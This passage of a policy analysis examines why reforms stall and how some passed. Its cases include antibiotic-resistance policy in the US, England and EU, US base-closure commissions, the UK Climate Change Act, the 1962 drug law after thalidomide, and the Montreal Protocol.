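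Researchers define deaths from antibiotic resistance in two ways. Suppose 30 patients die of a resistant infection, but 20 of them would have died even if the usual drugs had worked. The narrow definition includes only the 10 deaths that resistance caused, while the broad one includes all 30 in which a resistant infection played a part. The UK figure uses the broad definition and the European figure uses the narrow one. On the narrow definition, the UK toll is about 7,600.

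The Global Burden of Disease project, the main source of worldwide estimates, puts the narrow count for 2021 at 1.14 million deaths (range 1.00 to 1.28 million) and the broad count at 4.71 million (4.23 to 5.19 million). The choice of definition therefore changes the estimate far more than the statistical uncertainty does. The true uncertainty may be larger than these ranges, because many poor countries have few laboratories that test for resistance and the researchers fill the gaps with models.

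The United States is usually estimated to have 2.8 million resistant infections a year, causing 35,000 deaths. Hospital cases and deaths rose by at least 15% during the pandemic in 2020, according to the Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *The PASTEUR Act (S.4875)* (2026). England had more than 400 resistant infections a week in 2025, and the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026) reports that resistance is still getting worse.

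Resistance is a serious problem even by the lowest of these estimates, but few voters see it as a cause of death. Doctors usually record that a patient died of pneumonia or sepsis, and the deaths happen one at a time in different hospitals.

### A budget threat stops a regulator

Farmers have given livestock low doses of antibiotics in feed since the 1950s, partly to make the animals grow faster. In 1969 a British government inquiry, the Swann Report, recommended ending the drugs' use for growth. *Inside an Early Attempt to Restrict Antibiotic Use on Farms* (Schwartz, 2014) describes what happened next in the United States.

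The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines for people and animals, set up committees to study the question. One member, the microbiologist Stanley Falkow, had warned the agriculture department about resistance in 1970. In 1976 his subcommittee recommended banning low doses of penicillin and tetracycline in animals. The next year Donald Kennedy, a biologist whom President Carter had put in charge of the FDA, proposed banning both drugs from feed and requiring a vet's prescription for all other antibiotics on farms.

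Scientists and health professionals supported the proposals. Farmers and drug makers said the proposals lacked clear evidence and would be financially ruinous. They turned to Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee that controlled the FDA's budget, and Whitten threatened to cut that budget if the agency went ahead. A former aide to Kennedy said that Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above Kennedy, feared that Whitten would carry out the threat and that the damage might spread to the rest of the department. Kennedy shelved the proposals.

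The FDA could have adopted the 1977 proposals without a vote in Congress, so they were not a stalled reform in the strict sense, but a single legislator, Whitten, still stopped them. He had a form of agenda control because he could decide what went into the spending bill, and a budget threat of this kind is easy to make. Because the FDA gave way, he never had to cut anything or defend a cut in public, and no other member had to take a position.

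The opponents were right that the evidence was incomplete. Schwartz notes that research had shown how resistance genes could pass between bacteria, but had not traced a patient's illness to a particular drug on a farm, and still had not by 2014. A 1980 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that the evidence had neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health. The dispute was partly about who should bear the burden of proof. Kennedy thought a plausible route to serious harm was enough to justify a ban, while the farm lobby wanted proof that the harm had occurred.

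The proposals stayed open for 34 years. Advocacy groups petitioned the FDA to act on them and sued in 2011. The agency then withdrew the proposals and promised a new approach. In December 2013 it asked drug companies to remove growth promotion from the approved uses on their labels, and planned to put the remaining uses under a vet's supervision. All 26 manufacturers agreed to phase in the changes over three years. The FDA argued that a voluntary approach would work faster. Gail Hansen, a vet with the Pew Charitable Trusts, told Schwartz that the agency was taking "baby steps" because of what had happened in the 1970s.

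The voluntary plan still had an effect. FDA figures show that sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals fell by about 43% between 2015 and 2017, with the largest drop in the year the new labels took effect. The labels limited what farmers could do because US law forbids them to put a drug in feed for a purpose its label does not list. But the companies gave up less than they would have under the 1977 proposals, since farmers could still use many of the same drugs to prevent disease if a vet agreed.

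### A bill that never reached the floor

Some members of Congress tried to restrict the routine use of medically important antibiotics in healthy animals by law, since the FDA had not done so by regulation. The Preservation of Antibiotics for Medical Treatment Act would have withdrawn a drug's approval for this use unless its maker showed that the use did not endanger people by spreading resistance. This would have reversed the burden of proof that had helped the farm lobby in 1977.

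Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat with a degree in microbiology, introduced the bill in every Congress from 2007 until her death in 2018, but it never reached the House floor. From 2007 to 2011, her party held the majority and she chaired the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate in the House. She used that position to hold a hearing on the bill in 2009, but the committee responsible for health did not advance it.

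Her office counted 225 lobbying reports that mentioned the bill in the 2011–2012 Congress, and found that opponents of regulation had filed nearly 88% of them. The count fits Olson's account of concentrated costs, since drug makers and meat producers each had a lot to lose, while the patients who would gain did not know it. Because a lobbying report often covers many bills, nobody can tell how much of the spending went on this one. The imbalance does not prove that lobbying stopped the bill either, since organised industries also oppose many bills that pass.

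### Denmark and the European bans

Danish farmers were at least as exposed as American ones, because Denmark exports most of its pork. In 1995 the country banned avoparcin, a growth promoter closely related to vancomycin, which hospitals keep for serious infections. Poultry and pig producers voluntarily stopped using growth promoters in older animals in 1998 and in young pigs by the end of 1999.

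Danish farms used about 100 milligrams of antibiotics per kilogram of pig produced in 1992, and about 49 in 2008. After the ban, more piglets fell ill for a time and vets prescribed more drugs to treat them, but total use stayed well below its old level. Pig production kept growing, which counts against the American industry's claim that such a rule would be ruinous. Denmark's decision in the mid-1990s to stop vets from profiting on the antibiotics they sold also contributed to the fall.

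The EU banned avoparcin in 1997 and four other growth promoters in 1999. Pfizer, which made one of the four, asked the EU's courts to annul the 1999 ban, arguing that the science did not show a risk to people. In 2002 the court upheld the ban, ruling that EU institutions could act as a precaution without waiting for full proof. The EU banned the remaining growth promoters in 2006.

Sales of antibiotics for farm animals, adjusted for the number and size of the animals, fell by 53% in 25 European countries between 2011 and 2022. The ban on growth promoters came years earlier, so it can't explain most of this fall. National targets and the recording of each farm's use probably did more. Banning a drug for one purpose may leave total use almost unchanged if farmers can still get it for another, and this is also the main weakness of the American plan.

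These comparisons involve few countries, but they suggest that farm interests don't always block limits. Danish producers had a reason to accept limits because consumers at home and abroad were worried about antibiotics in meat. In the EU, the decision needed a qualified majority of governments, and no one person could block funding for the officials who proposed it.

### Hospital rules without a vote

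Regulators found a way to limit antibiotic use in hospitals without a new law. Antimicrobial stewardship consists of measures to ensure that patients get antibiotics and similar drugs only when they need them. For instance, a hospital might have a pharmacist review each prescription after two days, or require a specialist's approval for the newest drugs.

The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most US hospitals, began requiring antibiotic stewardship programmes in January 2017. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, proposed the same requirement in 2016 and applied it from March 2020. A hospital that lost Medicare payments would struggle to stay open, so the rule is close to compulsory. The agency could impose it under powers Congress had given it long before.

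The share of US hospitals that reported having all seven elements of a model stewardship programme rose from 41% in 2014 to 85% in 2018. All of that increase came before the Medicare rule took effect, although hospitals may have been preparing for it. The figures are self-reported and show whether a programme exists, not whether doctors prescribe less.

Hospitals had little reason to fight the rule. Stewardship takes some staff time but can reduce drug spending, and competing hospitals had to do the same. The rule doesn't cover most clinics and doctors' offices, where much of the unnecessary prescribing happens. Amanda Jezek of the Infectious Diseases Society of America told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, that these settings still have few stewardship programmes (*Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*).

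### Why a new antibiotic earns little

Suppose 4,000 patients a year have an infection that only a new drug can treat, and a course costs $8,000. The drug earns $32 million a year, from which its maker has to recover the cost of years of research and keep a factory running. If doctors also gave it to 40,000 patients who could have taken an older drug, it would earn $352 million, but bacteria would become resistant to it sooner. Doctors who follow good medical practice reserve the drug for patients who need it, so its sales stay low during the years when its maker is protected from cheaper copies.

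Many large companies have left the field, and several smaller ones have gone bankrupt even after winning approval for a new antibiotic. In September 2026 the drug company Merck announced it would stop selling Recarbrio, an antibiotic for resistant infections, in the United States. The FDA had approved it in 2019 and extended the approval to children in 2025. Merck cited a review of its product range and said safety played no part in the decision.

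Experts disagree about what the withdrawal means. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* quotes Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, an investment fund that drug companies set up to support antibiotic developers. Skinner sees a failed market and worries about children in particular, because smaller companies have completed only 10% of the studies in children that regulators require of them. Brad Spellberg, the chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, thinks the drug failed because it was hardly different from its competitors. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease doctor at Johns Hopkins University, says that patients with most of the infections the drug targeted have alternatives, but that it was one of few good options against a hard-to-treat strain of *Pseudomonas*.

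Poor sales of a new antibiotic can mean that doctors are rightly saving a valuable drug or that they don't need it. A government that paid for every new antibiotic would reward both valuable and unneeded drugs. Officials running a payment scheme have to tell them apart, and much of the argument in Congress has been about whether they can.

### The PASTEUR Act

A subscription payment is a fixed yearly fee to the maker of an antibiotic, regardless of how much of the drug hospitals use. The Pioneering Antimicrobial Subscriptions to End Upsurging Resistance (PASTEUR) Act would introduce such payments in the United States. Members of both parties first introduced the bill in 2020. It had still never had a floor vote when House members reintroduced it in early 2026. Five senators reintroduced it that June.

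The 2026 bill would spend $6 billion. Each contract would be worth $75 million to $300 million a year and last up to ten years, or until a cheaper copy of the drug came on the market. The government would pay the annual amount minus the company's net revenue from the drug. Under a contract worth $150 million a year, it would pay $110 million if the drug earned $40 million, and $70 million if the drug earned $80 million. The company would receive $150 million either way, so it would gain nothing by promoting the drug unless it expected to sell more than $150 million's worth a year.

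A drug with no sales could receive between $750 million and $3 billion over ten years, so $6 billion would pay for two drugs at the highest rate or eight at the lowest. Sales would reduce the payments, so the money would go further. In return, companies would have to guarantee supply, publish data on resistance, support stewardship and complete the studies regulators ask for after approval.

Jezek, who worked with the sponsors on the new text, said that lawmakers had found earlier versions too complicated and weren't sure they would produce good drugs. Some also thought the health department would have too much freedom to choose which drugs got contracts. The 2026 version therefore scores each drug on novelty, benefit to patients and benefit to public health. A drug needs a minimum score to get a contract, and drugs with higher scores get larger contracts. The bill would also set up an advisory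 group of specialists and patient advocates.

Lobbying by opponents explains this stall less well than it explains the farm bill's. No industry would lose heavily, and the cost, spread over ten years, is less than $2 a year for each American. But the $6 billion appears in the budget as a single sum, and it would go to drug companies, which many voters dislike, for medicines that most voters hope never to need. The bill stalls unless its supporters persuade Congress to choose it over other uses of the money, even if its opponents do nothing.

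The lawmakers' doubts were also reasonable. Sponsors can redesign a scoring system, but nobody knows in advance whether it will pick the drugs doctors end up needing. Other members have proposed a cheaper step, the Stop Superbugs Act, which would authorise the National Institutes of Health to support clinical trials of new antibiotics. That would lower development costs but wouldn't fix the weak market for these drugs.

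### England's subscription payments

England introduced subscription payments without a special law because NHS England, which runs the public health service, is a single large buyer and could write the terms into its contracts. It announced the idea in 2019 and in 2022 awarded pilot contracts to Shionogi for a new antibiotic and to Pfizer for an existing one.

Officials set the fee mainly by assessing a drug's value to the health service, including its value as a reserve. The later scheme sorts drugs into bands that pay £5 million to £20 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. Part of the payment depends on the company's performance. The budget of £100 million a year would cover between 5 and 20 drugs and costs about £1.45 per person in the UK. The UK's other nations can choose to join.

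The top English fee is about $26 million. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, so an equivalent American fee would be around $210 million. The PASTEUR Act's top fee of $300 million is somewhat more generous. A company needs fees from several governments, because neither country's payments would be enough alone, but each government benefits from a new drug even if it leaves others to pay for it.

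The expansion has been slow. NHS England opened the tender in August 2024, and its notice, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*, gave a start date of 1 April 2026. A government progress report of December 2026 moved the start to 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). Avoiding the legislature removes one set of veto points, but officials still have to run a tender, and the payments compete for funding with everything else the health service buys.

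### The EU's transferable voucher

The EU can't easily pay a subscription itself, because national governments run and fund their own health systems. In April 2023 the Commission proposed a reward that needs no public budget. A company that develops a priority antibiotic would receive a voucher that delays competition from cheaper copies of a medicine by one year. The company could use the voucher on the antibiotic or another of its medicines, or sell it to another company.

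The voucher was part of the largest revision of EU medicines law in twenty years. Parliament and the Council agreed on the text in December 2025. The Council adopted it on 28 September 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, 2026), and Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November. The law comes into force on 23 December 2026 (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). The voucher is available from then, but most of the law applies only from late 2028.

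Suppose a medicine earns €400 million a year and cheaper copies would halve what health systems spend on it. An extra year without copies costs them €200 million. If the medicine's maker buys the voucher from the antibiotic's developer for €150 million, the maker keeps the remaining €50 million.

Antibiotic developers receive a smaller share of what health systems pay when more vouchers are for sale. Suppose an extra year is worth €200 million to one company, €150 million to a second and €60 million to a third. If only one voucher is for sale, the first company has to outbid the second, so the developer gets at least €150 million. If three are for sale at once, the price may drop to about €60 million each. Health systems would then pay €410 million, and the three antibiotic developers would receive €180 million in total.

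This is why the law limits the scheme to five vouchers or 15 years, whichever comes first, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package* (2026). Companies must publish the price of any voucher they sell, which will show how much of the benefit reached the developer. A company can't use a voucher on a medicine whose EU sales exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years on the market. It must also use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the medicine's data protection, so that makers of copies have a few years' warning.

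The €490 million sales limit covers only the medicine's first four years. New medicines get at least nine years of protection, so the extra year would be the tenth or later. A medicine that sells slowly at first and very well afterwards would qualify, and governments would pay more than the limit suggests.

The Commission can withdraw a voucher if the company doesn't meet a request to supply the antibiotic, but only until the company sells the voucher. Parliament wanted stronger guarantees of supply but didn't get them, according to *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Parliament also wanted to vary the length of the extra protection with the importance of the antibiotic, and to pay companies as they reached development milestones.

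Parliament did win a voluntary subscription scheme, in which governments can jointly buy antibiotics under multi-year contracts that at least partly separate payment from the quantity supplied. Enacting the scheme does not commit any government to pay. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* includes a statement from a German network against resistance, which warns that the effect will depend on funding and urges the German government to provide it.

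Pink Sheet's *EU’s AMR Transferable Exclusivity Voucher Plan 'Not Fit For Purpose'* reported that the European Public Health Alliance, a campaign group, called the voucher "narrow and inefficient" before the law passed and warned that it could make the problems of resistance worse. The limits on number and sales in the final text address part of this criticism. The reward also doesn't depend on how much of the antibiotic is sold, so it doesn't encourage a company to oversell. But the voucher pays out once and early, so a company that has sold it gets no further reward for keeping an unprofitable drug available ten years later, as it would under a subscription.

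### Who pays, and who objects

The three payment schemes buy roughly the same thing but charge different people.

| Scheme | Who pays | Where the cost shows | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTEUR Act | US taxpayers | one sum of $6 billion in the federal budget | the money may go to drugs that doctors don't need |
| England's subscription | the health service | yearly fees in its spending on medicines | the fees are too small unless other countries pay too |
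| EU voucher | health systems and patients that use another medicine | a higher bill for that medicine, years later | it costs more than the developer receives |

The voucher may be the least efficient of the three, but it is the only one that a legislature has passed as a new scheme. Its cost is hard to see because no minister has to budget for it and nobody knows yet which medicine it will keep expensive, or for whom. Each country pays according to how much of that medicine its patients use, even if its hospitals never need the antibiotic.

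The clearest losers are makers of generic medicines, who lose a year of sales on each protected product. They are well organised, but the same law also helps them by letting them do more of their preparation before protection ends, so they can start selling on the first day. Negotiators may not have meant this as compensation, but it gave the companies a reason to accept the package. The PASTEUR Act is a standalone bill and contains nothing similar for members of Congress who doubt it.

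### Plans without money

Most governments have accepted that antibiotic resistance is a problem. According to the World Health Organization, 178 countries had drawn up national action plans by 2024, but only 11% of countries had given theirs a dedicated budget. In September 2024, governments at the United Nations promised that at least 60% of countries would have funded plans by 2030. Two years later, action lagged far behind the promises, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026).

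Ministers can publish an unfunded plan on antibiotic resistance and report progress to the UN without asking parliament for money or farmers to change anything. Some of the governments that haven't funded their plans are very poor, and spending on clean water or basic clinics may save more lives there than a resistance programme would.

Money does not guarantee results. The UK spent over £560 million on its antibiotic resistance programme between 2020 and 2024, and the Public Accounts Committee found progress in reducing antibiotic use in animals but very little in reducing resistant infections in people. The committee also noted that the targets for 2024–2029 are less ambitious than those they replaced. It blamed, among other things, too little use of diagnostic tests, old hospital buildings that are hard to keep clean, and staff shortages. A law on antibiotics would not fix the buildings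 or the staff shortages, which are mostly the responsibility of other parts of government.

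## Procedures and tactics that got stalled reforms through

The EU's antibiotic voucher became law inside a larger package, and England introduced its subscription payments by contract. Reformers who needed lawmakers to accept a visible cost have instead bundled many unpopular decisions into one, set targets that an independent body monitors, kept a bill ready until a disaster drew attention to it, or made it expensive for countries to stay outside an agreement.

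### One list of base closures

In the 1980s most analysts agreed that the United States had more military bases than it needed, but the Pentagon closed no major base between 1977 and 1991. A 1977 law required it to study the economic, environmental and strategic effects of each large closure, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* attributes the deadlock to incentives in Congress, where members bargained to protect each other's bases because a closure hurt one district badly and saved every taxpayer only a little. Many members also suspected presidents of both parties of threatening the bases of members who voted against them.

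Suppose 100 districts each have an unneeded base. Closing one costs its district 10 and saves every district 0.2, or 20 in total. Each closure is good for the country, but no member would propose closing their own district's base. If a commission puts 30 bases on a list, every district gains 6 in savings and 30 of them also lose 10. The list leaves 70 districts better off and 30 worse off, and should survive if members must accept or reject all of it. If they could amend it, each of the 30 would gain 9.8 by removing their own base and could trade votes with the others to do so.

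The order of decisions also matters. Before the commission chooses, each district has a 30% chance of being on the list and an expected net gain of 3, so every member has reason to vote for the procedure. Uncertainty about who would lose helps a good reform here, whereas it blocked one in Fernandez and Rodrik's main example.

Congress set up the first base-closure commission in 1988, and the defence secretary appointed its members. It listed 145 bases to close or reorganise. In early 1990 the next secretary, Dick Cheney, published his own list. The Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee rejected it for naming too many bases in Democratic districts. Congress then passed a law for three more rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995, none of them election years. For these rounds, the president nominated the commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. The Pentagon proposed closures,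 Congress's auditors checked its reasoning, and the commission could change the list. The president then had to accept or return the whole list.

Once the president sent the list to Congress, the closures went ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution rejecting the whole list within 45 days. The president had just approved the list and would probably veto such a resolution, so opponents in practice needed two-thirds of each chamber. Inaction by Congress, which kills most bills, therefore allowed the closures to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) records every floor vote on rejecting a list.

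| Round | Vote | For rejecting | Against | Share for rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | House, April 1989 | 43 | 381 | 10% |
| 1991 | House, July 1991 | 60 | 364 | 14% |
| 1993 | Senate, September 1993 | 12 | 83 | 13% |
| 1995 | House, September 1995 | 75 | 343 | 18% |
| 2005 | House, October 2005 | 85 | 324 | 21% |

The law also gave opponents a quick vote. A committee that did not act within 20 days lost control of the resolution, and floor debate lasted two hours at most. Either chamber can rewrite such rules for itself, and in 2005 the House allowed only the majority leader or a deputy to call for the vote. This restriction made little difference to the outcome, because the closures did not depend on a vote.

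The first four commissions recommended closing 98 major bases. The fifth, in 2005, accepted 86% of the Pentagon's 190 proposals, including 22 major closures, according to Government Executive's *House paves way for enactment of BRAC proposals* (2005). A 1996 RAND study of Californian communities found that some suffered, but much less than forecast.

### Why Congress stopped authorising rounds

The base-closure procedure has not produced a list since 2005. Mayer, in *The Limits of Delegation*, judges that it worked well at least until the 1995 round. That year's commission recommended closing air force repair depots at McClellan in California and Kelly in Texas. President Clinton accepted the list but planned to keep much of the work on site by handing it to private firms. Less than three weeks before the 1996 election, he told Kelly's workers that more than two-thirds of the jobs would still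 be there in eight years. Critics replied that keeping the work on site preserved the spare capacity the commission had wanted to remove.

The one-time costs of the 2005 round then rose from a planned $21 billion to $35.1 billion, mainly because of new construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019). The Pentagon asked for another round in each budget request for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress always declined. One analyst told The Washington Times (2012) that members disliked the process because they are "by design taken out of the process".

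Members also had reasons besides local jobs. Tilghman (2025), in *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*, reports that the five rounds had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions had estimated. The Pentagon puts the savings at $12 billion a year, and at that rate the rounds would pay for themselves in a little over five years. But government auditors concluded in 2022 that the savings estimate was probably out of date, and the Pentagon admitted that its records were incomplete.

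The evidence for many surplus bases is also weaker than it was in 1988. The Pentagon estimated in 2017 that roughly a fifth of its infrastructure was surplus, but the auditors found its method unreliable. In a briefing that reached Congress in January 2025, the Army reported about 2 million square feet of excess space and a shortage of about the same size, often in different places. A new round of closures might therefore save much less than its advocates expect.

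### A debt commission that needed fourteen votes

In January 2010 senators Kent Conrad, a Democrat, and Judd Gregg, a Republican, tried to apply a similar idea to the federal debt. They proposed a commission of eight Democrats and eight Republicans from Congress and two members of the administration, which would write a plan that both chambers had to vote on without delay. The Senate voted 53 to 46 for the proposal, seven votes short of the 60 it needed. CNNMoney's *Senate nixes debt commission* (2010) reports that influential conservative and liberal groups had criticised it. Seven Republicans who had earlier co-sponsored the proposal voted against it.

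President Obama then created a commission by executive order, led by former Republican senator Alan Simpson and Erskine Bowles, Clinton's former chief of staff. *Executive Order 13531* (Obama, 2010) gave 12 of its 18 seats to sitting members of Congress, but an executive order could not make Congress vote on the commission's recommendations. Gregg had warned that the legal guarantee of a vote was essential, according to *Senator Gregg* (Senate Budget Committee Republicans, 2010).

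In December 2010 the commission's plan won 11 of the 14 votes it needed. It would have cut deficits by $4 trillion over ten years, partly through $1 trillion in extra tax revenue, a 15-cent rise in the petrol tax and lower Social Security benefits, according to PBS NewsHour's *Debt Commission Fails to Send Plan to Congress* (2010). The seven opponents included the Democrat who chaired the Senate's tax committee and the Republican about to chair the House's, so even with 14 votes the plan would have gone to committees whose leaders opposed it. In March 2012 the House rejected a budget modelled on it by 382 votes to 38 (Taylor, *GOP-run House easily rejects bipartisan budget*, 2012).

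The base-closure commissions needed only a simple majority of their members and no vote in Congress. The debt commission needed 78% of its members and then the usual majorities in Congress. The kind of disagreement may also help explain why the results differed. Most members of Congress agreed that some bases should close but disagreed about which ones, and they could leave that choice to outsiders. On the debt, the parties disagreed about whether taxes should rise at all. A party that cares about that question has little reason to let outsiders settle it, so a more binding procedure would probably have failed to pass, as Conrad and Gregg's did.

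### Carbon budgets and an independent adviser

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 set an emissions target for 2050 and a series of earlier duties for reaching it. The government must set a limit on total emissions, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period about twelve years before the period begins. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends the limit and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can depart from its advice but must publish their reasons. They must also publish policies for staying within the limit. There is no fine for exceeding it, but campaigners can challenge an inadequate plan in court.

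Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, drafted a bill and in May 2005 launched a campaign called the Big Ask. Its supporters lobbied their own MPs, and 412 of the 646 signed a motion calling for a law. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, backed the idea in September 2006, and the Labour government promised a bill two months later. The House of Commons passed it in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. By then ministers had followed the committee's advice and raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions from 1990 levels to an 80% cut.

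The vote was easy partly because the Act itself did not make anyone pay. The taxes, bans and subsidies would come later, in other laws. Peter Lilley, one of the few Conservative opponents, complained that in the government's own first assessment, the highest estimate of costs was well above the highest estimate of benefits.

The UK stayed within its first three carbon budgets, measured here in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases.

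| Period | Limit | Emissions counted | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 2,982 | 1% |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 2,398 | 14% |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 2,153 | 15% |

These figures do not show how much the Act achieved. A recession cut emissions in the first period and the pandemic cut them in the third. Power companies had been replacing coal since the 1990s, and EU rules applied to much of industry. Disputes inside government are better evidence of the Act's effect. In 2011 several ministers wanted a weaker limit for 2023–2027 than the committee had advised. The cabinet adopted the committee's limit on condition of a review in 2014, which left it unchanged. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans did not meet the Act's requirements, and ministers had to rewrite them.

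The Act has been less successful at keeping the parties in agreement. In June 2019 Parliament raised the 2050 target to net zero, which requires the country to remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The Commons debated the change for about 90 minutes and approved it without a recorded vote. Reform UK promised in 2024 to scrap the target. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the whole Act, arguing that it had imposed costs and red tape without reducing global emissions. Theresa May, whose government had introduced the net zero target, condemned the pledge.

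An ordinary majority could carry out such a pledge, since no British Parliament can bind the next. The independent committee could not prevent this, because it only advises. But ministers would still have to defend repeal publicly, whereas without the Act a government could let its climate policy lapse by doing nothing.

### A drug bill and a disaster

In December 1959, Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on drug prices. In April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have made companies license a patented drug to competitors after three years, for a royalty. It would also have required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The law at the time required only evidence of safety, and a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

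Drug makers opposed Kefauver's bill, and the Kennedy administration gave it little help. In June 1962 administration officials met privately with Senate staff and industry lawyers and agreed to cut much of it. They had not invited Kefauver, who denounced the meeting on the Senate floor.

On 15 July the *Washington Post* reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide. Companies had sold this sedative in dozens of countries, and about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it in early pregnancy were born with severe malformations. Its American distributor had supplied it as an experimental drug to doctors, who gave it to some 20,000 patients. The Senate passed a strengthened bill by 78 votes to 0 on 23 August, and the House passed its version by 347 to 0 on 27 September. Kennedy signed the law on 10 October, 87 days after the story.

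The law required companies to prove effectiveness in well-controlled studies and wait for the FDA's approval, and it generally required researchers to obtain patients' consent. But the compulsory licences were gone, even though Kefauver had originally set out to address drug prices. Public alarm about malformed babies gave members a reason to vote for stricter testing but not for cheaper drugs.

The remedy did not closely match the disaster either. Thalidomide was unsafe, and in the United States the existing safety law had kept it off the market. Requiring proof of effectiveness addressed another problem, which turned out to be real. The FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market before 1962 and found about 1,050 of them ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients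 each year without making them better on average. Other researchers attribute part of the fall to different causes, since fewer new drugs were appearing in other countries too.

### Windows and focusing events

Kefauver's experience fits the account in the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon describes three processes that run largely separately. People come to see certain conditions as problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians want. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics change. An advocate with a proposal ready can then connect it to the problem and the politics, but the window soon closes. Kefauver had spent more than two years on a proposal before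 the thalidomide story appeared, and Congress had no time to write a new one.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or potentially harmful, and known to the public and officials at almost the same time. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the event alone does not determine the response. An organised community of scientists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better preparation. Hurricanes had no comparable group for many years, and Congress responded to them mostly with relief money.

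A disaster can help pass a bill that has already been drafted. From the mid-1970s Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a law about who pays for oil spills, largely because members were divided over whether it should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The spill made further delay harder to defend, though it did not settle the dispute over state laws. In August 1990 the Senate passed the Oil Pollution Act by 99 votes to 0 and the House by 360 to 0, and the Act let states keep their own laws.

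Other disasters produced no such law, and leaving them out would repeat the error that Geddes identified in studies of economic growth. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Within months, senators had a proposal ready to extend background checks to more gun sales. In April 2013 it won 54 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers in 2010 and caused a large spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the House passed a drilling safety bill by 209 votes to 193. The Senate never voted on it, and regulators tightened the rules under powers they already had.

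Gun control had public attention and a drafted bill, but senators already held firm, opposing positions, and well-organised voters on one side would punish any who changed their minds. The thalidomide disaster came when few members of Congress had taken a public position on drug testing. An event therefore helps most when a reform has stalled because it got little attention or because an interest group quietly blocked it, and much less when a large minority openly objects to the remedy.

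Waiting for a disaster is also a poor plan. No one controls when it happens, people have to be hurt first, and the law that follows may address whatever the already drafted text covers. Reforms can also pass without a disaster, as California's AI safety law did in 2025.

### Making it costly to stay out

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy this ozone. A country that cut its CFCs alone would bear the cost but share the benefit with the world, and its factories might move to countries without limits. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved it in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

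The protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of it taking effect, and later to stop selling to them. Restrictions on products such as refrigerators followed. The protocol could take effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it.

Suppose joining costs a country 4, and staying out costs it 10 times the share of the world market that has joined. When a tenth of the market has joined, staying out costs only 1, so no other country wants to join. Above 40%, every country does. The entry rule required a two-thirds share, at which staying out costs about 6.7, so the agreement was certain to begin past the tipping point. Trade limits change the prisoner's dilemma described earlier into something closer to choosing a common time, where each country wants to do what most others do.

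Poorer countries had less to spend on new equipment. If joining cost one of them 8, even a two-thirds share would not persuade it. The Montreal Protocol therefore gave developing countries that used few CFCs an extra ten years. China and India still objected that rich countries had caused the damage and would profit from selling the replacements. In 1990 members set up a fund to cover developing countries' added costs and agreed to phase out CFCs completely. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

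The Montreal Protocol might have failed without substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, had long opposed regulation. In 1986 it accepted international limits, knowing that it could develop alternatives if rules created a market for them. Worldwide limits also protected it from cheaper foreign producers. The industry therefore had less to lose from the treaty than the farm or drug lobbies did from the bills they fought.

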